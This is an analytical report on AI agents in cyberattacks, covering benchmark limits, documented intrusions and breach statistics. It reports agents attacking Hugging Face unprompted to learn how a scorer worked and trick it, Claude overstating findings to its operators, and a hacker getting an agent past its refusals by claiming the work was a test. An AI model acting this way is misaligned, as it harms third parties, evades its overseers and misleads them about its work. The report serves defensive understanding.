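Many tests reuse puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the solver proves success by producing a hidden string of text called a flag. Solutions to old puzzles are widely available online, so they are probably in the models' training data. For this reason, *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), which tested agents on three well-known practice machines, warns that breaking into a machine does not prove that the agent worked out the attack by reasoning.

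Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, ran six models on 240 puzzles, for 1,435 attempts in all. Two other AI models then checked the record of each attempt to see whether the agent had carried out a real exploit before the flag, the puzzle's answer, appeared. Agents had done so for only 62% to 87% of the flags, depending on the collection of puzzles. Counting only demonstrated exploits lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed the ranking of the models considerably. Security researchers who rechecked a sample without seeing the AI models' verdicts agreed with about nine in ten of them.

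Most of the doubtful flags do not seem to have come from memory. In 127 cases the flag appeared first in the model's reasoning, and human reviewers concluded that the model had worked it out in 115 of these and recalled it in nine. However, this method cannot distinguish a model that remembers a published solution and performs it step by step from one that invents the solution. Milner and colleagues cite another study, CTFusion, that addresses this problem by comparing old puzzles with new ones. Agents solved 14.4% of a reused set but only 6.3% of puzzles from live competitions. Allowing an agent to search the web raised its score from 12.6% to 24.1%, and several of its answers came from public solutions.

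How much memorisation matters depends on the attack. An agent that has memorised how to exploit an old flaw will do just as well against an unpatched server as one that worked out the method itself. Memorisation is a much bigger problem when predicting from these tests how well agents will exploit zero-days, which they cannot have memorised.

### Partial credit and repeated attempts

GPT-5.5 scored 31.7% inside company networks. Liu and colleagues gave credit for each captured machine, so the score does not mean that GPT-5.5 seized control of a third of the networks. The best agents captured nearly everything in some networks and never got past the first machine in others. Partial credit shows progress that an all-or-nothing score would hide, but how much that progress matters depends on the attacker's aim. One captured machine may be enough to steal a customer list but not to shut down the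 whole company.

Results also depend on the number of attempts, because several of these tests count a target as solved if any of three or five attempts works. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, but the real figures are lower.

| Test | Average per attempt | At least one success | Expected from the formula |
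|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, practice websites (5 attempts) | 42.7% | 73.3% | 94% |
| GPT-4, known flaws with descriptions (5 attempts) | 40.0% | 86.7% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5, web applications (3 attempts) | 16.1% | 28.2% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5, company networks (3 attempts) | 31.7% | 43.9% | 68% |

The shortfall means that agents tend to succeed repeatedly on some targets and fail repeatedly on others. A criminal whose agent has failed twice against one firm would usually do better to send it to another. This favours broad attacks on many weak targets over persistence against a single strong one, at least until the models improve. Repeated attempts in a laboratory also avoid the main risk in Lohn and Jackson's phishing model, because a failed attempt on a test server alerts nobody.

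### Planted flaws and missing defenders

Each of the 300 servers had a flaw that would let an attacker in. Real attackers can't count on this, and they also have to decide where to spend their effort. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) tested that decision by running 40 web services at once and letting the agent choose which to attack, though every service still had a flaw. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 11 of the 40. Four of the six models went through all 40 services within their budgets, so they did not fail for lack of time to look.

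This objection applies less to Zero Energy than to any of the other tests, because AISI did not plant a route and the agents still found one. Zorz reports that a mistake in the setup of the range's router helped the agents by letting them reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the patches issued since September 2026.

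The range differs from a real company in ways that could help either side. It has no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on and an attacker would have to deal with. It also has no old, forgotten machines or staff who reuse passwords, both of which often make an attacker's work easier.

The most important thing missing from the Zero Energy range is a human or AI team to investigate alerts from the automatic security software on its machines. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given an attentive security team time to notice the intruder and cut it off. AISI did not measure whether such a team would have noticed the agents.

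Several of the test networks that Liu and colleagues built have antivirus software, decoys that raise an alarm or a simulated defender who reacts to suspicious activity. The agents could recover when antivirus software blocked them, but they repeatedly set off the decoys and left warnings in the logs. An attacker who needs to stay hidden for weeks could not accept these alerts, though they might not matter to one who wants to steal a file and leave.

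*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a working Windows network with protection switched on. The agents attempted two attacks, one of nine tasks and one of ten, starting from a machine the attacker already controlled, and each task was checked separately. Agents that followed a plan written by an expert completed more tasks than agents that planned for themselves, but agents failed often in every arrangement. They issued commands that did not work and lost track of credentials they had collected. Some failures came from instability in the test network, so the results may understate what the agents could do.

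*The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, a promotional paper from the security-agent developer Alias Robotics, reports that attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55% when an automated defender changed the network's settings during the attack. The wide range suggests that the outcome depended heavily on the network, but the result fits the other evidence that agents have more trouble with a network that reacts. Skilled agents can nevertheless do well outside a simulation. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues report that an agent came second in a comparison with ten human professionals on a live university network of about 8,000 machines.

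## Reported intrusions carried out by agents

Attackers have used agents against real organisations since at least the summer of 2025. At first a person directed the agent closely, but by the autumn of 2026 some attackers were writing a few lines of instructions and leaving the agents to work alone. Few public reports give all the numbers needed for the break-even rule (attempts, successes and cost), but those on one campaign from September 2026 come close.

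### Attackers who directed the work

In August 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data and threaten to publish it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. In ransom notes, the criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

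The criminal gave the agent standing instructions and a cover story about authorised security testing. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find weak ones, helped during the break-ins and sorted the stolen files. It also used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. Anthropic did not report what the campaign cost or whether any victim paid.

Anthropic has described the division of labour between the agent and the humans in two ways. In August it wrote that the agent made both tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take. Three months later, when comparing the case with a more automated one, it wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop directing operations". Both could be true, since an agent can choose the files while a person decides which victim comes next, but they show that even a single company uses words like "autonomous"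 loosely.

The ransomware gang Aur0ra used an AI agent to help break into at least seven firms, according to a Reuters story that Claims Journal carried in August 2026. The victims included a Belgian maker of cleaning products, a German garage-door manufacturer, a Scottish body that certifies helicopter landing sites and a Louisiana title insurer. The agent came from Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX now owns, and ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 28 chat sessions between April 8 and May 21, a hacker gave short instructions and the agent replied with technical advice. It refused a handful of times, but the hacker almost always got past the refusal by starting again and insisting that the attack was a test.

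Eyal Sela of Gambit Security, the Israeli firm that found the chats, guessed that the agent made the hackers 30% to 50% faster. If so, an attempt that used to take $500 of skilled labour would cost between $333 and $385. The saving would help a gang already attacking firms of this size, but it would not make the small accounting firm worth attacking, because an attempt on that firm is worth only $40.

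Reuters could not establish how much the agent contributed to each break-in, and none of the six victims it identified answered its questions. Aur0ra has claimed at least 20 victims in all, so it may have attacked many of them without the agent.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) notes that several of the most serious break-ins in the report came from operations in which a human directed every step. It describes a suspected Russian espionage group in which a person made each targeting decision. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took mail from at least eight. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. The group used agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product began to detect it.

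### Agents that did most of the work

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to five, the success rate was about 10% to 17%.

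People chose the targets and approved the important steps: moving from reconnaissance to attack, using stolen passwords on further systems, and deciding what data to take. Claude did most of the work between these approvals. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a flaw, exploit it and explore the system behind it, and a human took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort a database, and the human's part took five to twenty minutes.

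Anthropic estimated from the speed, number and pattern of requests that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but it did not publish the calculation. In the two examples, the human accounted for only about 3% to 5% of the time, so the estimate presumably also covers tasks such as setting up the campaign. The share of work is also an awkward measure of autonomy, because ten minutes spent deciding whether to attack a government agency may matter more than four hours spent scanning it.

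Claude often overstated its findings to its operators, and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. The operators had to check every result, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some outside security researchers were sceptical of the report because it offered little evidence they could check. It named no victims and gave no technical indicators, the traces of an intruder that other organisations can look for on their own networks. Nobody outside Anthropic could test the 80% to 90% estimate either. Anthropic's September 2026 report does include indicators for several of its cases.

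By then, Anthropic had found criminals, political activists and students working in the same way. One French-speaking activist, working alone in the spring of 2026, attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations they were tracking. The stolen data included party donor and member records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and students' applications.

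The activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer access to a model and show which account to bill. The break-even rule sets almost no limit on an attacker in this position, because someone else pays for the model and an extra attempt costs the attacker close to nothing.

A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, attackers broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They also collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all of the work. Attacking a shared supplier changes the break-even rule by raising the value of a success, since one can be worth as much as hundreds of separate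 break-ins.

Other campaigns achieved less than their scale suggests. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, repeating a method that had worked once. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach it failed. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations. Anthropic describes three whose systems the group entered or whose data it took. The group also had agents search security products for unknown flaws while its members were away, and one search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

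Anthropic observed that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and made money from them. All the attackers in these cases used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models. The cases therefore provide little evidence of what criminals could do with the best systems in the laboratory tests.

### The campaign against 1,200 websites

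On September 25, 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker used instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters to set agents attacking online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, according to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), another Reuters story. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the cybersecurity company NorForge, could watch the agents because the hacker had left Cairn, the open-source agent platform, exposed to the internet.

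The agents used a mixture of DeepSeek's models and Claude Code. Fagerland estimated that they consumed about $5,000 worth of tokens, which allows a rough calculation:

- Success rate: 100 ÷ 1,200, or about 8%
- Cost per attempt: $5,000 ÷ 1,200, or about $4
- Cost per success: $5,000 ÷ 100, or $50

In the hypothetical attack on accounting firms, each attempt costs $5 and works 2% of the time. Attempts in the real campaign cost slightly less and succeeded about four times as often. The targeted shops blocked about 92% of attempts, but if a breach were worth $2,000 to the hacker, they would have had to block about 99.8% to make the campaign unprofitable.

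GPT-4's attempts on practice websites in 2024 also cost a little over $4 each and succeeded far more often, 43% of the time. But every practice site had a planted flaw, and GPT-4 had at most ten minutes to find it. The agents in the 2026 campaign typically needed around 23 hours for a successful break-in. A person paid $500 per eight-hour day would have cost more than $1,400 for 23 hours of work. The agents must also have worked on many sites at once, because a single agent would have needed about three years to try all 1,200 if the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones.

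Fagerland, who has worked in computer security for nearly three decades, was impressed by some of the attacks. In one, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for related systems, found a less obvious one and spent hours working out how to exploit a subtle flaw in it. "It's not script kiddie stuff," Fagerland said, using slang for amateurs who run other people's attack programs.

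The value of the breaches is much less certain than their cost. Reuters identified several victims from the hacker's data and asked them about it:

- Deere, which makes farm equipment, had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information.
- SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said that the attack had hit a separate site containing only product support information and that it had contained the threat.
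- Cummins, which makes engines, was investigating a possible attack on a website run by one of its suppliers.

Two smaller businesses also confirmed break-ins, and the other victims did not reply. Reuters could not determine how much data the hacker took. Getting into a product support site is only the initial-access stage of an intrusion, and some of the 100 breaches may have been worth less than the $50 they cost. The count of 100 may also include false successes, because it comes from the agents' activity and Claude had exaggerated its results in the espionage campaign.

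Other attackers clearly took something valuable. Fagerland found about two dozen copies of Cairn that people were using maliciously. One user stole a large collection of credit card data, and another tried to have agents rob a cryptocurrency exchange. Earlier, in September, Gambit documented a series of agent-driven attacks that breached 25 companies and took at least 600,000 card records, an average of at least 24,000 per company. If each record sold for only ten cents, the average breach would bring in at least $2,400.

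Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, said that a price of $50 per breach "fundamentally changes the economics of exploitation". Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, also reports an October attack on the coding platform OpenCode that affected 1.4% of its users, some of whom lost as much as $1,700. OpenCode's founder said that an autonomous model had been attacking its systems for 48 hours straight. This case is weaker evidence of autonomy than the logs Fagerland read, because a victim can't easily tell how much a person was doing.

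### Google's reports of automated exploitation

In April 2026 Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence work, said that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were not yet widely seen, but that she expected them "very, very soon" (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*).

Two weeks later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that a group of criminals had planned to attack many organisations through a zero-day in a popular system administration program. Google believed that AI had helped them find and exploit it. The exploit let an attacker who already had a valid password get past the second login check. Google says it worked with the program's maker to disclose the flaw and may have prevented the attack.

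Google had "high confidence" in AI's role, mainly because the exploit code had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. Google also argued that language models find this kind of flaw, a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, more easily than conventional tools do.

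Attacks sped up over the summer. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case that Google reported in September, in which attackers took over a cloud system and then used agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords and other credentials, all in less than six hours. Another campaign began four days after flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers, became public, and it hit hundreds of organisations that used the program. The security company GreyNoise found that the attackers gained administrative control of one victim's network within minutes of entering it. The attackers probably used language models to write the exploits and compile lists of targets, but it is less clear how much a person did during the attacks.

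Even so, Google said in September that it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous process against real targets, but on November 16 it reported one. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a program called exploit_agent, which Google found on a server its operator had left exposed. The program continuously compared popular web applications before and after each patch. When it identified a likely flaw, it wrote an exploit and ran it automatically. It could use several models, some from commercial providers and some run locally.

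The same server held data from victims. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in the program were in Russian, but Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, notes that Google did not name a group or a state. Neither Riley nor Otto gives the number of victims, the success rate or the cost, so nobody can apply the break-even rule to this case.

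The server also held ordinary scripts for guessing passwords, so the stolen data alone does not prove that the automated process worked. But Kelli Vanderlee, a senior Google analyst, said the attackers had used the process to gain access to organisations. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was more cautious in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), describing a system built to turn a new patch into "an attempted break-in" with nobody directing the individual steps.

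A person still had to build exploit_agent, connect it to models and start it. After that, it began work on new patches without further instructions. Google thinks attackers may find working from patches more efficient than hunting for zero-days, because a patch limits how much code the model has to search. Google also found that agents running without restrictions leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect.

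### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on a set of security problems called ExploitGym, without the safeguards it applies to public products. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed the incident at OpenAI's request and found that the agents already had a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

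The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Earlier accounts had suggested only one or two, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were copies of a small number of models, so 700 measures how much work went on in parallel rather than how many different attackers there were.

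Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and moved through several groups of internal machines over a weekend. The company found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets. It replaced the credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the incident to the police, but did not yet know who was responsible. The company used an open-weight model to analyse its log of the attack, which contained more than 17,000 events, after commercial models refused to help.

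Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. Forlini (2026) gives the dates in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The main attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI had an internal alert on July 19, and on July 20 its staff found evidence that their own agents were responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had also missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks, and the agents had entered other outside companies' systems.

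The incident provides some evidence of how agents fare against a monitored network, a question the laboratory tests left open. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort alerts, detected the intrusion only after the agents had spread. The company has since changed its system so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

A criminal could not easily have repeated the attack at the time. OpenAI had let some of the agents use far more computation than its customers can buy, and one of the models was not available to the public. The harm was limited partly because the agents were looking for information about a test, whereas an extortionist with the same access could have used the credentials to do more harm.

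### Competing claims to be first

Anthropic called the espionage campaign the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", though people still approved each move to a more serious stage. Anthropic also claimed it was the first documented case of an agent gaining access to confirmed high-value targets, such as large technology companies and government agencies. Both claims are consistent with Joyce's April 2026 statement, which was about fully agentic attacks becoming widespread.

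Google's narrower claim in May was that it had, for the first time, identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had developed. The French-speaking activist may have had such an exploit at about the same time. That spring, the activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and it worked on at least four sites. Anthropic did not publish the case until September.

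Otto's headline is too broad in calling the November case the first fully automated AI cyberattack. No person directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, and the agents that Fagerland watched in October also found and exploited weaknesses without supervision. Vanderlee more carefully described exploit_agent as the first example Google had identified of an attacker automating the discovery of a flaw, the writing of the exploit and the break-in. Neither Otto nor Riley reports when exploit_agent began operating, so it is unclear whether it came before the campaign against the online shops. All of these claims depend on when somebody noticed an attack and reported it publicly.

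### How the cases came to light

| Case | Organisations or sites attacked | Break-ins | How investigators found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | Not reported | Potentially 17 or more | Anthropic found it among its own users |
| Aur0ra | Not reported | At least 7 | The gang exposed its server |
| Espionage, 2025 | About 30 | "A handful" | Anthropic found it among its own users |
| French-speaking activist | 42 | At least 14 | Anthropic found it among its own users |
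| Online shops | More than 1,200 | More than 100 | The hacker exposed the agent platform |
| exploit_agent | Not reported | Not reported | The operator exposed the server |

Every attacker in the table either left something open to the internet or used a company's model while that company was looking for misuse. An attacker who avoided both mistakes, by running an open-weight model on a secured server, would be much harder to find. Public reports therefore probably undercount intrusions by agents and miss the most careful attackers.

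Success rates, by contrast, are probably too high, because campaigns that break into nothing are rarely reported. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases. The 8% success rate is unusually informative because it includes the failures, but the hacker who attacked the online shops was the most prolific that Fagerland observed, so an average user of Cairn may well have done worse.

Most of the organisations reporting these attacks have a commercial interest in the subject. NorForge, Gambit, GreyNoise and Google offer security products or services. Anthropic sells the model that several of the attackers used, and its espionage report advises security teams to try AI for defence. These interests are a reason to look for outside confirmation, though they do not make the reports false.

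Independent confirmation is strongest for the Hugging Face incident, where the victim and OpenAI published separate accounts and the reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Reuters examined the attackers' data in the Aur0ra and online-shop cases, and several of the shop campaign's victims confirmed an incident. The espionage campaign and exploit_agent have much less independent support, though the strongest claims about automated attacks by spies and criminals rest on them.

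## The simple weaknesses that let attackers in

An agent needs little skill to break into a poorly secured system. In early 2026, a criminal with limited skills used commercial AI models to help break into more than 600 firewalls by guessing passwords. Surveys of thousands of breaches give a rough idea of how common such weaknesses are, but their results differ widely because they sample different victims.

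### The attack on 600 firewalls

A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Administrators change its settings through a login page, which outsiders should not be able to reach. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes a campaign against Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls from January 11 to February 18, 2026. A Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group looking for money, searched the internet for FortiGate login pages and tried commonly reused passwords on them. The attacker got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had exploited any flaw in the firewalls. The owners had exposed the login page, chosen a weak password and not required a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

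A firewall's settings file contains passwords and a description of the network behind it. The attacker used AI-written programs to sort the stolen files, then logged in to victims' internal networks. In several organisations the attacker took over the central directory of accounts and copied every credential in it. At least one chief administrator had a password that was either weak or the same as one stored in the firewall. The attacker also targeted backup servers, as ransomware gangs often do before they encrypt files, but AWS doesn't report any ransom demands.

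The attacker used at least two commercial models. One wrote most of the tools and drew up attack plans with time estimates and expected success rates. The other helped when the attacker got stuck inside a network. Once, the attacker gave a model a victim's full list of machines and working passwords and asked how to get further. AWS rated the attacker's skill as low to medium and thought a campaign of this size would previously have needed a larger, more skilled team. But a person still seems to have run the tools, so this campaign was less autonomous than the later attacks on online shops. Password-guessing programs are much older than language models, so AI probably helped more after the break-ins than during them.

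The attacker usually failed against better-maintained targets. According to the attacker's notes, attacks repeatedly failed because the target had patched the software, closed the connection an attack needed, or ran a version the flaw did not affect. When an exploit failed, the attacker could not repair it or improvise, and moved on to an easier target. In the notes on one confirmed victim, the attacker described the victim's most important systems as "well-protected".

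AWS could read these notes because the attacker had left them unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. They are unusually direct evidence of what stops this kind of attacker. AWS does not say how many firewalls the attacker tried, so nobody can calculate a success rate. AWS also suspects that some organisations owned several of the firewalls, in which case there were fewer than 600 victims.

### What the breach surveys count

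Three reports give a broader picture:

- Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), from the US telecoms company, combines cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. It covers more than 22,000 breaches in the year to October 2025.
- Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers incidents that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated in 2025.
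- Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) covers break-ins to customers' systems on Google's cloud. It also gives separate figures from Mandiant for incidents on all the major cloud services.

| Cases | Entry through software flaws | Entry through weak or stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon, year to October 2025 | 31% | 13% |
| Mandiant, all cases, 2025 | 32% | 9% |
| Mandiant, ransomware cases, 2025 | 27% | 30% |
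| Mandiant, cloud cases, 2025 | 6% | 16% |
| Google Cloud customers, first half of 2025 | 2.9% | 47.1% |
| Google Cloud customers, second half of 2025 | 44.5% | 27.2% |
| Major cloud services, second half of 2025 (Mandiant's cases in the Google Cloud report) | 2% | 21% |

(The 30% for ransomware adds together password guessing, at 20%, and stolen credentials, at 10%. Mandiant's 9% for all cases leaves out guessing.)

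The same Google Cloud report gives both 44.5% and 2% as the share of attacks that began with a software flaw during the same six months. The higher figure is for flaws in programs that customers had installed on machines rented from Google and had not patched. Some of those attackers only wanted to use the machines to mine cryptocurrency. The lower figure is for incidents serious enough for Mandiant to work on, most of which involved data theft. Much of that data was in online business software, which the provider patches, so a login was more useful to attackers than a software flaw. They often got one through voice phishing, in which a caller pretends to be a colleague or the IT department. This was the most common way attackers got in across Mandiant's cloud cases over the whole year, at 23%.

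The surveys also count only the first step of each break-in. In Verizon's data, attackers began with a stolen or guessed credential in 13% of breaches but used one at some point in 39%. An attacker who enters through a flaw often needs passwords to go further.

Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that, for the first time in the survey's 19-year history, stolen credentials were not attackers' most common way in. Part of the change comes from Verizon's method. Verizon added a category for elaborate deception, such as voice phishing, which took some cases away from credentials. Their share fell from 22% to 13%, but would have fallen only to 16% without the new category. Verizon also collected more data in bulk from large extortion campaigns, in which criminals sometimes use a single flaw against hundreds of victims. The extra data may have contributed to the rise in the share of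 software flaws from 20% to 31%.

The shift on Google's own cloud is even less certain. Google calls the data a subset of observed activity and gives no case numbers. The percentages for the first half of the year all fit a total of 34 cases, which would make 2.9% a single break-in, and those for the second half closely fit 81, though multiples of these totals would fit too. The categories may also have changed. Google reports that one type of flaw, which lets an attacker run code remotely, rose from 2.9% to 13.6%. But 2.9% is also the first-half figure for all software flaws, so either no other type appeared then or Google did not count the others.

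Google suggests that its stronger default settings closed the easier routes and pushed attackers towards software flaws. The figures don't really support this, because weak or missing credentials made up about half of the cases that did not involve a software flaw in both periods. AI is not an obvious explanation either. In an unofficial Security Boulevard post, *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1 2026) Is Out!* (2026), a Google employee writes that "a dozen more mundane answers may be correct". One is that attackers rushed to exploit serious flaws in two popular programs late in the year.

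### How much skill a software flaw requires

Breaking in through a software flaw can take very little skill. Verizon examined 991 flaws from a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Attackers targeted nearly half of them on an average of 96% of days. Of these, 80% dated from before 2024, so users had had about two years to install a patch. Anyone can look up a flaw that old, and often a working exploit for it.

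However, the three flaws that Mandiant encountered most often in 2025 were zero-days in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Finding each one took skill, but less skilled attackers could then use it. At least four groups probably used the SAP flaw before the patch came out in April, and six more used it afterwards. The 31% and 32% in the table therefore include attacks that took anywhere from almost no skill to rare skill.

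Criminals who use AI also seem to rely mostly on familiar methods. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 people it had penalised for malicious hacking-related use of its models between March 2025 and February 2026. The typical offender sought help with about 15 different techniques. Verizon counted the known malicious programs that already used each technique, and the median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique found in one known program or none. The data can't reveal a completely new technique, because Anthropic had sorted all the activity into an existing catalogue. They also exclude anyone Anthropic did not catch, and they end before most of the agent-run attacks of 2026.

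### Trying every exposed system

When a weakness is old and simple, automation mainly changes how many systems an attacker can try. Verizon's internet scans found between 45,000 and 50,000 discontinued wireless modems whose management page anyone could open. Mining companies and utilities use modems like these to connect remote equipment. Trying 50,000 modems at five minutes each would take a person about two years of full-time work. A program could do it far faster, and if 1% of the modems still had a guessable password, it would get into 500.

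Attackers could automate that first step long before language models existed. But they still had to look through the systems they had broken into and decide what was worth pursuing, and 500 break-ins would have overwhelmed a small gang. The firewall attacker used AI-written programs to do much of this sorting. An agent could also act on the results.

Many owners of old systems have also been safe because attackers lost interest. Verizon modelled six years of attacks on about 1,000 known flaws and found that the chance of renewed attacks roughly halves once a flaw has gone 30 days without an attack. It halves again by 90 days and again by about nine months. After a year, the flaw is about as unlikely to be attacked as one that nobody had ever exploited. Verizon thinks this is because attackers can maintain only so many exploits and scan for only so many flaws at a time, and warns that AI could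 remove that limit. If it does, an organisation that skipped a patch three years ago can no longer count on attackers ignoring the flaw.

Attackers can profit from a break-in without exploiting the access themselves, because they can sell it to other criminals. In the offers that Verizon examined, an ordinary account on a victim's network typically cost about $700 and an administrator's account about $1,300. The campaign against online shops cost about $4 per attempt. At that rate, an attacker selling ordinary accounts would break even if one attempt in 175 worked. These are asking prices, though, and they would probably fall if agents greatly increased the supply of stolen access. Access to a shop's website may also be worth less than access to a company's internal network.

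Attempts that take little effort also weaken the old advice that an organisation only has to be harder to break into than its neighbours. That advice works when an attacker has time for only one target. An attacker who can try every organisation will break into each vulnerable one, even if many others are easier to attack.

### What basic protections achieve

The recommendations in these reports overlap heavily, and few of them are new:

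- Keep management pages off the public internet.
- Require a second proof of identity for every remote login, preferably a physical security key or a passkey.
- Use a different password for each system, and give each account only the access it needs.
- Patch the devices that face the internet, and keep a list of what they are.
- Store backups separately, in a form that even an administrator cannot alter.
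- Make help desks verify callers before they reset a password.

The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* matches Verizon's findings to a standard list of such controls. But there is much less evidence of how many break-ins each control prevents. Breach surveys include only successful attacks, so they omit cases where a second login check stopped an intruder. Verizon acknowledges that its data can show correlation but not cause.

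Email phishing fell from 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 to 6% in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary by the executive in charge of Mandiant's consultants, links the fall to better automatic controls. But attackers responded by phoning their targets, and voice phishing reached 11%. Mandiant also changed its phishing categories for the 2025 figures, which may account for some of the fall in email phishing.

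Backups and recovery plans make a successful attack less profitable. In Verizon's data, 69% of ransomware victims refused to pay in 2025, up from 65% the year before, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. Verizon attributes this partly to victims' greater resilience. The refusal rate comes from only 400 cases, so the four-point rise could be due to chance. If the trend is real, it helps every potential victim by lowering the ransom that attackers can expect.

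Many organisations have yet to put basic security measures in place. Verizon looked at companies that provide services to others and found that only 23% had fixed every missing or faulty second login check on their cloud accounts. Weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months to fix in half of cases, even though a company can change a password without waiting for a software maker to release a patch.

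### Attacks that get past the basics

Verizon concludes that defenders need "refinement, not revolution", and Kutscher writes that the vast majority of successful intrusions still come from human and systemic failures. He adds that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. These judgements fit the data, which stop in 2025. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), published in September, reports that during 2026 attackers moved from asking chatbots for advice to having agents run multi-stage attacks. Later that month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws, and which types they find.

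Good passwords and quick patching would not have stopped the first attacks on the SAP, Oracle and Microsoft software, because the attackers needed no password and no patch existed. An ordinary second login check also doesn't stop a caller who persuades the help desk to reset it, as one criminal group did repeatedly. In these cases, basic protections can still limit what the intruder does next. Google Cloud describes attackers who entered through a compromised software supplier, then used a language model to help them move from one programmer's computer to full control of the victim's cloud systems in under 72 hours. They relied on the trust between the cloud and the service that built the victim's software, so tighter permissions might have contained them.

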